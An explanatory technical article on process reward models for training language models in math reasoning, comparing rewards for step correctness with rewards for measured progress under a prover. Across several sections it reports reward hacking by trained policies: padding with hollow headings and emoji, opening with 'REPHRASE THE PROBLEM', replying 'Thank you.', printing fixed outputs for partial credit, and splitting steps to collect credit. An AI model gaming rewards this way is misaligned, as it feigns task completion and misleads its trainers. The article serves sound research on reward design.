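# Rewarding measured progress instead of step correctness in process reward models

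## Background: how a reasoning step gets a reward

A process reward model (PRM) scores the individual steps of a language model's reasoning. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several candidate solutions, or to train the language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training procedure makes the rewarded steps more probable. The usual score marks a step as correct or incorrect. An alternative rewards progress, which is how much a step raises the chance that the solution ends in a correct answer. The choice matters in training because the model learns to produce steps that score well, and a solution full of high-scoring steps can still leave the problem unsolved.

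### Steps, prefixes and values

A language model writes its solution to a math problem piece by piece. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, split a solution at its line breaks and treat each line as one step. The problem and all the steps so far form the prefix. In reinforcement learning terms, the prefix is the state and the next step is the action. Adding a given step to a prefix always produces the same longer prefix, so the only randomness is in which step the model writes. In robotics, the result of an action can also be uncertain, because a gripper may drop what it reaches for. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe the same process with single tokens (the word fragments a model emits one at a time) as the actions. They point out that the number of possible prefixes grows exponentially with length,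 so a reward model has to score many prefixes unlike any in its training data.

A policy is a rule for choosing the next step. At each prefix, it gives every possible step a probability. The language model in training is the base policy, written π. Sampling from a prefix until the solution ends produces a rollout. A checker then compares the final answer with the known answer and assigns an outcome reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. An outcome-optimal policy has the highest possible expected outcome reward.

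The value V(s) is a policy's chance of success from prefix s. The Q-value Q(s, a) is its chance of success once it has added step a. Their difference is the advantage, or progress, of the step:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Take the problem of adding up the multiples of 4 from 1 to 100, and a middling policy with invented probabilities.

| Prefix | Next step | Probability | Q | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
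| Problem only (V = 0.40) | Restates the question | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Problem only (V = 0.40) | Rewrites the sum as 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 25) | 0.3 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Problem only (V = 0.40) | Miscounts the multiples | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| After the rewriting (V = 0.60) | Adds correctly, answers 1300 | 0.6 | 1.00 | +0.40 |
| After the rewriting (V = 0.60) | Slips in the addition, answers 1200 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.60 |

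The value of a prefix is the average of the Q-values of its possible next steps, weighted by how often the policy takes them: 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.40. Progress, weighted the same way, therefore averages to zero at every prefix, and a step makes positive progress only if its Q-value is higher than the prefix's value. Researchers can't read these values directly from a real model, so they estimate them by sampling rollouts from a prefix and counting how many succeed.

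Q-values and progress can rank steps in opposite orders. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, one candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and another, from a different prefix, raises it by 0.20. The first step still has the higher Q-value because its prefix already had a higher chance of success.

All these quantities depend on the policy. A stronger solver might recover from the miscount nearly every time, so the miscount would barely lower its chance of reaching the right answer. Setlur and colleagues make use of this dependence by having their process advantage verifiers predict progress under a second policy, the prover (μ), instead of the base policy.

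### From reward to training

Policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that most of this work uses, raise the probability of each step in proportion to its credit. In a formula adapted from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, the update to the model's parameters θ points in the direction

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)\right]$$

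Here the solution has $H$ steps, and the gradient term is the change in the parameters that makes step $a_h$ more probable at prefix $s_h$. The credit for that step is $c_h$, and the update makes the step more likely if $c_h$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Several choices of credit give the same update on average, as long as they all derive from the same reward. Schulman and colleagues list, among others, the total reward of the attempt, the reward that follows the step, the Q-value and the advantage. These choices differ in how much the estimated update varies from sample to sample, and the advantage is close to the least noisy.

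Once a PRM pays a reward $r_h$ for each step, there are two ways to turn the payments into credit, and these are not equivalent. Summed credit gives a step its own process reward and those of all later steps:

$$c_h = r_h + r_{h+1} + \dots + r_H$$

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, call this the canonical form in reinforcement learning, usually with a discount factor that shrinks the later terms. Single-step credit gives a step only its own process reward, $c_h = r_h$.

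Suppose the PRM rewards progress, and the policy in the table rewrites the sum as 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 25). This step earns 0.20. Its summed credit is 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60 if the addition then goes well, and 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40 if the addition goes wrong. Its single-step credit is 0.20 either way. Summed credit reflects where a step leads, but it also includes the rewards for every later step, so the total can grow with the number of steps. Single-step credit avoids this growth but ignores what the step makes possible. Setlur and colleagues combine the two by applying the outcome reward to each step through the base policy's Q-value, which reflects the expected final outcome, and counting the process reward for the current step only.

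### Why outcome rewards are sparse

In Pan and colleagues' formulation, when the only reward is for the outcome, every step except the last earns zero, so the rewards for a whole solution sum to the last step's reward. Common training methods then spread that reward evenly over all the tokens, which, as *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) points out, ignores which steps contributed to the success or failure. If a solution has nine good lines and a mistake in the tenth, all ten lines receive the same credit.

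The signal also gets weaker as problems get longer. If a solution needs fifty independent intermediate results and the model gets each one right nine times in ten, it solves the problem in about one attempt in two hundred. The other attempts earn zero, even those that get only the last result wrong. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*. For n subproblems, each solved with probability p once its prerequisites are in place, they find that the signal-to-noise ratio of the outcome-reward gradient shrinks like $p^{n/2}$. In one of their simulations, the first success took more than 12 million samples.

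At the far end lies a problem on which every attempt fails. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at the same problem and credits each one with its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all the attempts fail, each reward equals the average and every credit is zero. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures, when each attempt succeeds with probability p:

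$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, this comes to about 99% at p = 0.5, under 8% at p = 0.01, and zero at p = 0. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of such training, records a run in which the model could not do the task at all and the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 training steps. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that the model can still change during such a run. Many training set-ups include a penalty for straying from a reference model, and with no reward signal, only that penalty affects the parameters.

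In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) reproduced the problem under controlled conditions. They asked a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never found one, and outcome-based training left its success rate at zero. Step-level credit did no better when the rollouts used to compute it never succeeded, because a step shows no progress if the chance of success is zero both before and after it. Mixing in easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes each, worked without any change to the algorithm.

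Step rewards can provide feedback between the start and end of a solution, provided the measurement distinguishes one failed attempt from another. In *T1* (2026), a paper on training command-line agents, complete successes were rare at first, and attempts that met some of a task's requirements earned the same zero reward as attempts that met none. Counting the individual checks that each attempt passed turned those zeros into graded rewards.

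### Two scores for the same step

An outcome reward model is trained to take a problem and a complete solution and return one score, while a process reward model is trained to return a score for each step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls this a difference in granularity, but granularity alone doesn't determine what a step's score should measure.

A step's reward can measure either local correctness, which is whether the step contains an error in itself or given the steps before it, or progress, which is how much the step changes the policy's chance of success. The two often agree. The miscount in the table, for example, is wrong and lowers the chance of success. They disagree on the first row, which restates the question. The restatement is correct, so it gets full reward for correctness, but the policy's chance of success is 0.40 both before and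 after it, so it gets no reward for progress.

Policies can learn to exploit this gap. Setlur and colleagues trained a policy using the prover's Q-value, rather than the prover's progress, as the process reward. Restating the problem doesn't reduce a capable prover's high chance of success, so the policy was rewarded for restatements that made no progress. It learned to begin its solutions with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and run the rest of the solution together. When asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 can form, it answered 104,005 instead of 12,650.

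A correctness score can also discourage incorrect steps that would have helped the model. Setlur and colleagues argue that a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it discovers an answer.

### Safe partial work

The restatement is a small example of safe partial work, meaning steps that reliably earn process reward but do not lead to a finished solution. A policy rewarded for intermediate steps may collect reward for such work and never attempt the risky step that finishes the problem.

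Rewarding correct steps can lead a policy to add useless steps instead of attempting a hard one. Suppose a PRM gives +1 for a correct step and −1 for an incorrect one, with another +1 for a correct final answer. The policy has done the easy part and has a 0.2 chance of getting the decisive last step right. Attempting that step has an expected reward of 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4. Stopping gives 0, and adding a true but useless remark gives +1, so the policy gets the most reward by writing remarks. With outcome reward alone, the attempt would have an expected reward of 0.2 and the other options would give 0, so an optimal policy would attempt the step.

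Cheng and colleagues observed something very close to this. They trained a PRM on human judgements of whether each step was correct, then used it with summed credit to train a language model. Preparatory "thinking" steps scored well and faulty solution steps scored badly, so training made the thinking steps more likely and the faulty solution steps less likely. They call the result "only thinking, not solving". Training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the average score over five math benchmarks had fallen to around 30, from 39.5 before training. Adding outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

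Partial credit for a whole answer carries a similar risk. In an experiment in *Agnostics* (2025), a paper on teaching models to program in less common languages, a program received a reward of 1 if it was fully correct and 0.2 if it ran without error but printed the wrong output. The models began submitting programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0", because this was the easiest way to get a reward, even though a correct program earned five times as much. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues prove for a simplified class of policies that rewarding a mediocre answer can delay training for an arbitrarily long time if the starting policy is more likely to produce that answer than the best one.

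There are therefore two ways to end up with safe partial work. The reward can make it the best-paid behaviour, as in the arithmetic above, or it can leave full solutions on top and still trap the training on the way there. Paying for progress is no automatic escape from either. Fu and colleagues note that if progress means the number of intermediate results reached, an attempt that reaches many of them and then fails can out-earn one that solves the problem by a shorter route. Defining progress as a change in the chance of success ties the payment more closely to the outcome, and a theorem on reward shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999 identifies one form of added reward that leaves the best policies as they were. How far that protection extends to progress rewards as people actually use them depends on four questions:

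1. Do progress rewards leave the outcome-optimal policy unchanged?
2. Do they remove the incentive to stop at safe partial work?
3. Can researchers measure progress well enough to reward it?
4. Does any of this beat rewarding outcomes alone?

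## The case for rewarding correct steps

The first step rewards for language models were based on correctness, and the best argument for rewarding correct steps is that the reasoning matters as well as the answer. A model can reach the right answer by a wrong route, as when two errors cancel out. Outcome reward then makes those errors more likely, along with the rest of the solution. A progress reward can do the same, because a false step still counts as progress if it makes the right final answer more likely. Anyone who needs the argument as well as the answer, such as a student, needs false steps to be labeled as false.

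### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured "trace error", the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. People checked the reasoning in 200 correctly answered problems per model from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One model, which learned from final answers alone apart from five worked examples in its prompt, had a trace error of 19.8%. Another, which learned to imitate human-written solutions, had a trace error of 11.4%. The two missed the final answer about equally often, on 23.5% and 22.3% of problems respectively. The raters disagreed a good deal, so the trace errors are rough.

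Training with a PRM reduced the trace error to 3.8%. The lowest error, 3.4%, came from a model trained with an outcome reward model, which was itself trained without step labels. Uesato and colleagues found that this reward model's scores agreed more closely with step correctness than with the outcome labels used to train it, though they warn that this may be specific to GSM8K. Both policy models had also first been trained on human-written solutions. The experiment therefore supports judging steps with a learned model but leaves open whether that model needs human step labels.

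Annotators looked for the first major mistake in each solution. A step counted as a major mistake if it was incorrect, or if nobody could reach the right solution from there without undoing it, so a true statement that led to a dead end also counted. They labeled every step before the mistake "correct", and the mistake and everything after it "incorrect". This produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

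The training procedure treated each step as a separate episode. At each prefix, the model generated 96 candidate steps, the PRM selected the best one, and the model continued from there. The developers then fine-tuned the model on the resulting solutions. No step received credit for the scores of later steps, so a long solution had no advantage over a short one.

### The PRM800K labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and about eighty times as many labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. The labellers mostly saw solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions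 this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

Lightman and colleagues tested the PRM by having it choose one of 1,860 solutions that a model based on GPT-4 wrote for each of 500 held-out problems. The PRM scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. The chosen solution was right 78.2% of the time. The PRM did better than an outcome reward model and a majority vote at every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number rose. On recent science and math exam questions, with 100 samples each, the PRM chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

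The two reward models were trained on different solutions, which could have explained the gap. Lightman and colleagues therefore used the large PRM to label identical training sets for smaller reward models, with either step labels or outcome labels. The models trained on step labels still performed better.

Their explanation is that step labels locate the first error. For a correct solution, a step label and an outcome label carry the same information, but for a wrong one, the outcome label shows only that there is a mistake somewhere. Nearly every attempt at a hard problem contains a mistake, so another "incorrect" label gives the reward model very little new information, while the mistake's location is still informative. Finding that location takes little extra work when there is no answer key, because checking a solution by hand already means looking for its first mistake.

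People can check labels of step correctness, which matters for oversight. Lightman and colleagues argue that a PRM directly rewards reasoning that humans endorse, while an outcome reward can teach a model to exploit flaws in the outcome measure. But checking has limits. *PRO-Step* (2026) trained a PRM for models that search for documents before answering, using labels from another language model. Its researchers agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50 solutions. A frontier model also audited the labels. Its agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for the reasoning steps in between. The labels for those steps depended on whether the text added new and useful information. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, but the result suggests that judges agree much better on whether something is right than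 on whether it helps.

The labels in PRM800K also reflect usefulness. A "neutral" step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a "positive" step must also make progress towards the solution. Early in the project, labellers built solutions one step at a time from the model's suggestions, and many got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that barely advanced the solution. Yet the PRM ranked solutions slightly better when neutral steps counted as positive (78.2%) than when they counted as negative (77.4%).

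Ignoring progress did no harm there because the PRM only chose among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the solution-writing model on the scores, so it was never rewarded for producing neutral steps. The re-ranking result is strong evidence that step labels help to find good solutions, but weak evidence about what a policy will write once those labels become its reward.

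### Labels without labellers

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with labels computed from sampled completions. To label a step, the method takes a solution to a problem with a known answer and cuts it off after that step. A second language model, the "completer", finishes the solution N times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The "soft" label is the fraction of completions that reach the known answer. The "hard" label is 1 if at least one completion does and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues used eight completions per step and trained their PRM on the hard labels.

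Nobody checks the step itself in this procedure. If the completer has a chance Q of succeeding after the step, and the completions are independent, the step gets the label 1 with probability

$$1-(1-Q)^N$$

In the earlier example, miscounting the multiples of 4 left the policy with a 0.10 chance of success. With that policy as the completer and eight completions, the miscount would be labelled "correct" 57% of the time. With 64 completions, it would almost always be labelled "correct". Wang and colleagues may have seen this effect when they labelled 160 steps by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions from a large model, but accuracy fell as the number of completions rose, and they suspected false positives.

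A hard label is therefore a thresholded estimate of success. In the terms used for progress rewards, the completer is a prover, and the label depends on whether the prover's Q-value is clearly above zero. The label doesn't subtract the value of the prefix, so a step that restates the question still gets a positive label as long as the completer can solve the problem. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* accordingly classifies such labels as "value" and human labels like PRM800K as "correctness", although both are usually called process rewards.

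The threshold can also take the prefix into account. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) judges most steps by comparing their sampled success rate with that of the prefix, which brings the label close to progress. Human reviewers corrected 46 of the 450 labels they checked.

Math-Shepherd's scores worked well in training at first. Wang and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model a reward at the end of every step, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common policy gradient algorithm. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. When they used an outcome reward model instead, its accuracy reached 81.8% and 31.3%. They capped sequences at 512 tokens and used a very low learning rate, which may have limited how much the model could exploit the scores.

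### What happens when the scores are added up

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, got a very different result using labels made in much the same way. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on math problems with PPO. The model started at 24.90% on MATH and reached 30.58% when the only reward was for a correct final answer. Adding an outcome reward model's score left accuracy almost unchanged, at 30.57%. Adding the PRM's score for every step cut accuracy to 11.16% after the first of five rounds of training, and it fell further after that.

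The model had learned to pad its solutions. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began one sample with brief headings such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9 without doing any of the work they described. It then kept adding steps that were just a single word or an emoji. The PRM gave these low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20 in the part that Gao and colleagues print, but the scores still added up, and the whole sample earned a return of 146.42.

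A sum of positive scores has no ceiling. If every step scores at least some small amount ε, a solution with n steps earns at least

$$r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n \ge n\varepsilon$$

which exceeds any fixed reward for a correct answer once n is large enough. Gao and colleagues gave a correct answer a weight of 5 and each step score a weight of 1. At 0.12 per step, 42 empty steps are worth more than solving the problem. Only the maximum length of a response, and the penalty for straying from the original model, hold the total down.

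Discounting would limit the total reward, but with a discount factor of 0.99, an endless run of identical steps would still earn a hundred times as much as a single step. Shifting the scores so that bad steps fall below zero removes the reward for emoji, but not for correct remarks that lead nowhere. The PRM that Cheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K gave incorrect steps negative scores, and summed credit still led to the collapse into "only thinking, not solving".

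Gao and colleagues tested several repairs on artificially padded solutions. Subtracting a fixed penalty per step, or dividing the total by the length, still favoured some kinds of repetition over the correct solution. Their "Clip" method worked better. It subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so a good step gets no reward and a bad one gets a negative reward. Padding can no longer raise the total, and accuracy recovered to 30.30%, about the same as with success reward alone. Their other repair, "Delta", rewards each step by the difference between neighbouring scores, which is also the idea behind the argument from potential-based shaping.

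### Valuing a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues keep the correctness scores and blame the sum. When developers use a PRM for re-ranking, they commonly judge a solution by its lowest-scoring step, on the reasoning that one error is enough to spoil it. Cheng and colleagues apply the same rule to training in a method called PURE, which maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n)\right]$$

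Let w be the position of the worst step. The credit for step t is then

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Min-form credit gives the worst step's score to that step and every step before it, and gives later steps zero. Suppose three steps score 0.9, −0.6 and 0.8. Summed credit gives them 1.1, 0.2 and 0.8, so before any baseline is subtracted, the faulty middle step gets positive credit because the next step scored well. Min-form credit gives them −0.6, −0.6 and 0.

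In practice, PURE uses a smooth version of the minimum. It multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores,

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

and then adds up the results as usual. As the temperature T approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score. Cheng and colleagues set T to 0.1.

The change made a large difference. The table shows average accuracy over five math benchmarks for the best checkpoint of each run. For the combined reward in the last column, only a tenth of the problems had known answers.

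| Model | Before training | Outcome reward only | PRM only, min-form | PRM plus some outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training with the PRM reached the same accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% as many steps as training with outcome reward alone. The headline score of 53.3 overstates the benefit, because most of the lead over outcome reward comes from one benchmark. In that run, the combined reward scored 82.5% on AMC23, against 60.0% for both of the other rewards. Over the other four benchmarks, it leads outcome reward by about 0.6 points. The gain on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B is smaller but more convincing, because it appears on four of the five benchmarks.

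Using the minimum also did not end reward hacking. Cheng and colleagues list three forms of it. The first, "only thinking, not solving", came from summed credit. In the second, the model wrote its entire solution as one enormous step. This happened because they first subtracted the baseline, an average that training takes off each reward, once per step, although the min-form total does not grow with the number of steps. If the worst score is 0.5 and the baseline is 0.1, the opening of a one-step solution gets a credit of 0.4, while the opening of an equally good ten-step solution gets −0.5. Spreading the baseline over tokens solved the problem.

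In the third form, the model stopped solving problems and answered with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty response. The PRM scores each step without access to what follows, so a harmless opening gets a high score even when it is the whole response. This happened in every experiment that used the PRM as the only reward. In the main run it began at training step 270, when the PRM's reward rose and the share of correct answers fell sharply. Adding outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented it.

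Summing step scores rewards padding. Taking the minimum instead favours short solutions, because adding a step can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged but can never raise it. If the PRM has a 5% chance of marking any given step wrong, independently of the others, a one-step response has no steps marked wrong 95% of the time, a ten-step solution 60% and a twenty-step solution 36%. Lightman and colleagues noticed a similar, slight bias against long solutions when they multiplied step probabilities. It did little harm in re-ranking, where every candidate was a full attempt at the problem. But a policy in training can choose its own length, and the minimum by itself rewards it for writing as little as possible, even if it doesn't finish the solution.

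Outcome rewards did not prevent every failure either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards, training collapsed at step 365, within five updates of the first long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct. The PRM did not detect these solutions because its training data contained no such repetition.

### Rewarding the steps before the first error

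In *Save the Good Prefix*, a more recent paper, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) defend correctness labels without relying on exact scores. They point out that nobody can say whether a step deserves 0.7 or 0.8, whereas the first error has a definite position that researchers can check against human annotations. They use the PRM only to find that position, and only in attempts that end in a wrong answer.

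Liu and colleagues found that 88% of 3,000 failed attempts had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average the correct part made up 34% of the steps. They also had a model continue from the correct beginnings of failed attempts on 30 competition problems. On eight problems, at least one continuation succeeded even though all 32 original attempts had failed. This comparison favors the method because it allowed far more continuations than original attempts, with 32 continuations from each of up to 32 beginnings per problem.

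The method initially gives every token of a correct solution a credit of 1. In a failed attempt, tokens in the rewarded part before the error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. Training then subtracts the group's average credit. If every attempt at a problem fails and the rewarded part is a third of each, the average is about 0.17, so tokens in the rewarded part end up with +0.33 and the rest with −0.17. Outcome reward would have given every token zero.

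The PRM found the exact position of the first error in 63.2% of the test solutions. In another 25.0% it stopped too early, which Liu and colleagues consider harmless because the rewarded steps are still correct. In 7.3% it stopped too late and would have rewarded an error. Compared with GRPO, the method raised average accuracy over eight benchmarks from 33.7% to 35.4% on one model, from 36.6% to 38.0% on a second and from 42.9% to 44.8% on a third. Blending the PRM's average step score into the final reward did worse than GRPO on all three models.

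The model learned to game even this restrained use of the labels. When all the text before the first incorrect step earned credit, it split its work into many tiny steps so that more of the text came before the incorrect one. Liu and colleagues mostly stopped this by withholding credit from a stretch of text just before the error, as long as the question itself. They concede that the method still depends on the model numbering its steps and that the length of this stretch is a rule of thumb.

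Another way to avoid a PRM's errors is to check steps without a learned model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has models build solutions from predefined operations, each with declared input and output types. A program checks every step against these declarations. The check needs no labels, and a model can't fool it with persuasive wording, as it might fool a learned PRM. But the check only works when steps are written in this formal way, and a step can pass it without contributing anything to the answer.

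## The case for rewarding progress under a prover

A type check can confirm that a step is well formed but not that it helps. Setlur and colleagues argue that a step reward should measure how far the step moves the solution towards a correct final answer. They therefore reward the change in the chance of success instead of the chance itself, and they measure that change under a prover, a second policy that finishes the solution from a given prefix.

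### Separating a step from its prefix

Automatic labels such as Math-Shepherd's depend on the Q-value, which mixes the merit of a step with that of the prefix before it. Setlur and colleagues' example of the two steps, one worth −0.05 and the other +0.20, comes from beam search, which builds solutions step by step and keeps only a fixed number of prefixes at a time.

The policy samples several next steps from each of these prefixes, a verifier scores the results, and the search keeps only the best. In their example, the search keeps two prefixes and samples three steps from each. The last column shows the Q-value plus half of the progress.

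| Prefix | Step | Q | Progress | Q + 0.5 × progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (V = 0.60) | A | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.525 |
| First (V = 0.60) | B | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.450 |
| First (V = 0.60) | C | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.750 |
| Second (V = 0.30) | D | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.600 |
| Second (V = 0.30) | E | 0.35 | +0.05 | 0.375 |
| Second (V = 0.30) | F | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.225 |

Ranking by Q-value keeps C and A and drops the second prefix, along with D, the step that made the most progress. Ranking by progress keeps D and C, as does the mixed score whenever the weight on progress is above 0.2.

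The example is less decisive than it looks. Suppose the Q-values are exact and the policy finishes one solution from each prefix that the search keeps. Keeping C and A then produces at least one correct solution 86.5% of the time, compared with 85% for C and D. A is therefore the better choice, even though the policy reached it by a bad step. Rewarding progress can improve the search only if the search keeps branching, so that variety among the early prefixes helps later, or if the scores contain errors. Setlur and colleagues rely on variety, and they limit the claim to searches that can keep only a few prefixes.

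One of their experiments suggests that errors in the learned Q-values also matter. They tested how well each score predicted, partway through a solution, whether the base policy would reach a correct answer. The Q-value plus weighted progress predicted this better than the Q-value alone at every step. But an exact Q-value is the best possible prediction of the base policy's success, so the improvement must come from compensating for errors in the learned one. The prover was a Best-of-4 version of the base policy, so its progress can be calculated from the base policy's Q-values before and after the step. Progress could therefore add only the previous prefix's score, which helps smooth out noise in the current one.

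### The objective and the effective reward

For training, Setlur and colleagues add the prover's progress to the usual objective:

$$\ell(\pi) = J(\pi) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(s_1,\dots,s_H) \sim \pi'}\left[\,\sum_{h}\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s_h)\,A^{\mu}(s_h, a)\right]$$

J(π) is the expected outcome reward, and α sets the weight of the process reward. The inner sum averages the prover's progress over the steps that π might write at prefix $s_h$. The prefixes come from solutions by π′, the base policy before the current update. Training holds the distribution of these prefixes fixed when computing the update to π. The progress term therefore accounts for how a change in π alters the steps written at a given prefix but, unlike the outcome term, ignores the resulting change in which prefixes are reached.

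Differentiating at π′ = π gives a policy gradient in which the credit for step $a_h$ is

$$c_h = Q^{\pi}(s_h, a_h) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h)$$

Setlur and colleagues call this credit the effective reward. It includes the prover's progress from only the current step because the objective holds the distribution of prefixes fixed.

The effective reward can reinforce a good step in a failed attempt. In the earlier attempt at adding up the multiples of 4, the policy rewrites the sum correctly and then makes a mistake in the addition. The outcome reward is 0, and the policy's average at the opening prefix is 0.40, so outcome reward alone gives the rewriting a credit of −0.40. If the rewriting makes 0.20 more progress under a prover than the policy's average step there, a weight of α = 3 changes the credit to −0.40 + 0.60 = +0.20, and the policy becomes more likely to rewrite the sum even though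 it got the answer wrong. Setlur and colleagues, who used α = 3 to train a 9-billion-parameter model, see this as the main benefit of progress rewards, because the policy keeps trying promising openings that it can't yet finish.

The credit needs both terms. With a very large α, the policy would learn to choose whichever step makes the prover most likely to reach a correct answer. That could make the policy slightly better than the prover, but it would be writing steps for another solver to complete. Setlur and colleagues compare the progress term to imitation learning for this reason, and they keep the base policy's own Q-value in the credit so that the policy can become much better than the prover.

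With single-step credit, the argument for rewarding progress over Q-values depends on sampling noise. At a given prefix, the prover's value $V^\mu(s_h)$ is the same whichever step the model writes next. Subtracting it from every step's credit leaves the average update unchanged, so rewarding $Q^\mu$ and rewarding $A^\mu$ push the policy in the same direction on average. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge this for an idealised update that covers every possible step, but real training samples only a few. If the prover succeeds 98% of the time from nearly every prefix, rewarding $Q^\mu$ gives almost any sampled step a large positive credit, and sampling noise hides the small differences between steps. Setlur and colleagues blame this noise for the policy that learned to open with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM".

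If training instead adds up the step rewards over the whole solution, the choice between advantages and Q-values matters even without noise. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that any policy's advantage can serve as an optimal process reward, while Q-values can lead to worse policies.

### Choosing the prover

The obvious prover is the base policy itself. In that case the credit is $Q^\pi + \alpha A^\pi$, and after subtracting the prefix's value it becomes

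$$(1+\alpha)\,A^{\pi}(s_h, a_h)$$

This is the credit from outcome reward alone, multiplied by a constant. Adding progress therefore keeps the update's direction and makes it 1 + α times as long, which is equivalent to raising the learning rate, although Setlur and colleagues describe the two updates as exactly the same. The equivalence holds only on average. A trained verifier's estimate of a step's progress may be less noisy than the outcome of a single attempt, so rewarding even a policy's own progress could speed up training.

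A very weak prover fails from nearly every prefix, and a very strong one succeeds from nearly every prefix. Either way, its chance of success barely changes from one step to the next, so progress is close to zero everywhere and the effective reward reduces to the outcome reward. A useful prover has to be good enough to finish some solutions but weak enough that the base policy's mistakes lower its chance of success.

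Best-of-K policies offer a way to adjust a prover's strength. A Best-of-K prover samples K completions from the base policy and succeeds if at least one is correct, assuming that it can recognise the correct one. Its Q-value is

$$Q^{\mu}(s,a) = 1 - \left(1 - Q^{\pi}(s,a)\right)^K$$

On a hard prefix, the base policy's Q-value might be 0.05 after one step and 0.15 after another. On an easy prefix, the two values might be 0.80 and 0.90. The gap under the base policy is 0.10 in both cases.

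| K | 0.05 becomes | 0.15 becomes | Gap | 0.80 becomes | 0.90 becomes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.278 | 0.180 | 0.960 | 0.990 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.185 | 0.478 | 0.293 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 0.337 | 0.728 | 0.391 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 32 | 0.806 | 0.994 | 0.188 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

With K = 4, the low Q-values become about 0.19 and 0.48, nearly three times as far apart, while the high ones become almost equal. With K = 32, the prover is so strong that even the gap at the hard prefix shrinks again. The formula's result always rises with the Q-value, so a Best-of-K prover ranks any two steps at a prefix in the same order as the base policy. It changes how much the difference between them counts, adding a lot of credit where the base policy mostly fails and hardly any where it mostly succeeds.

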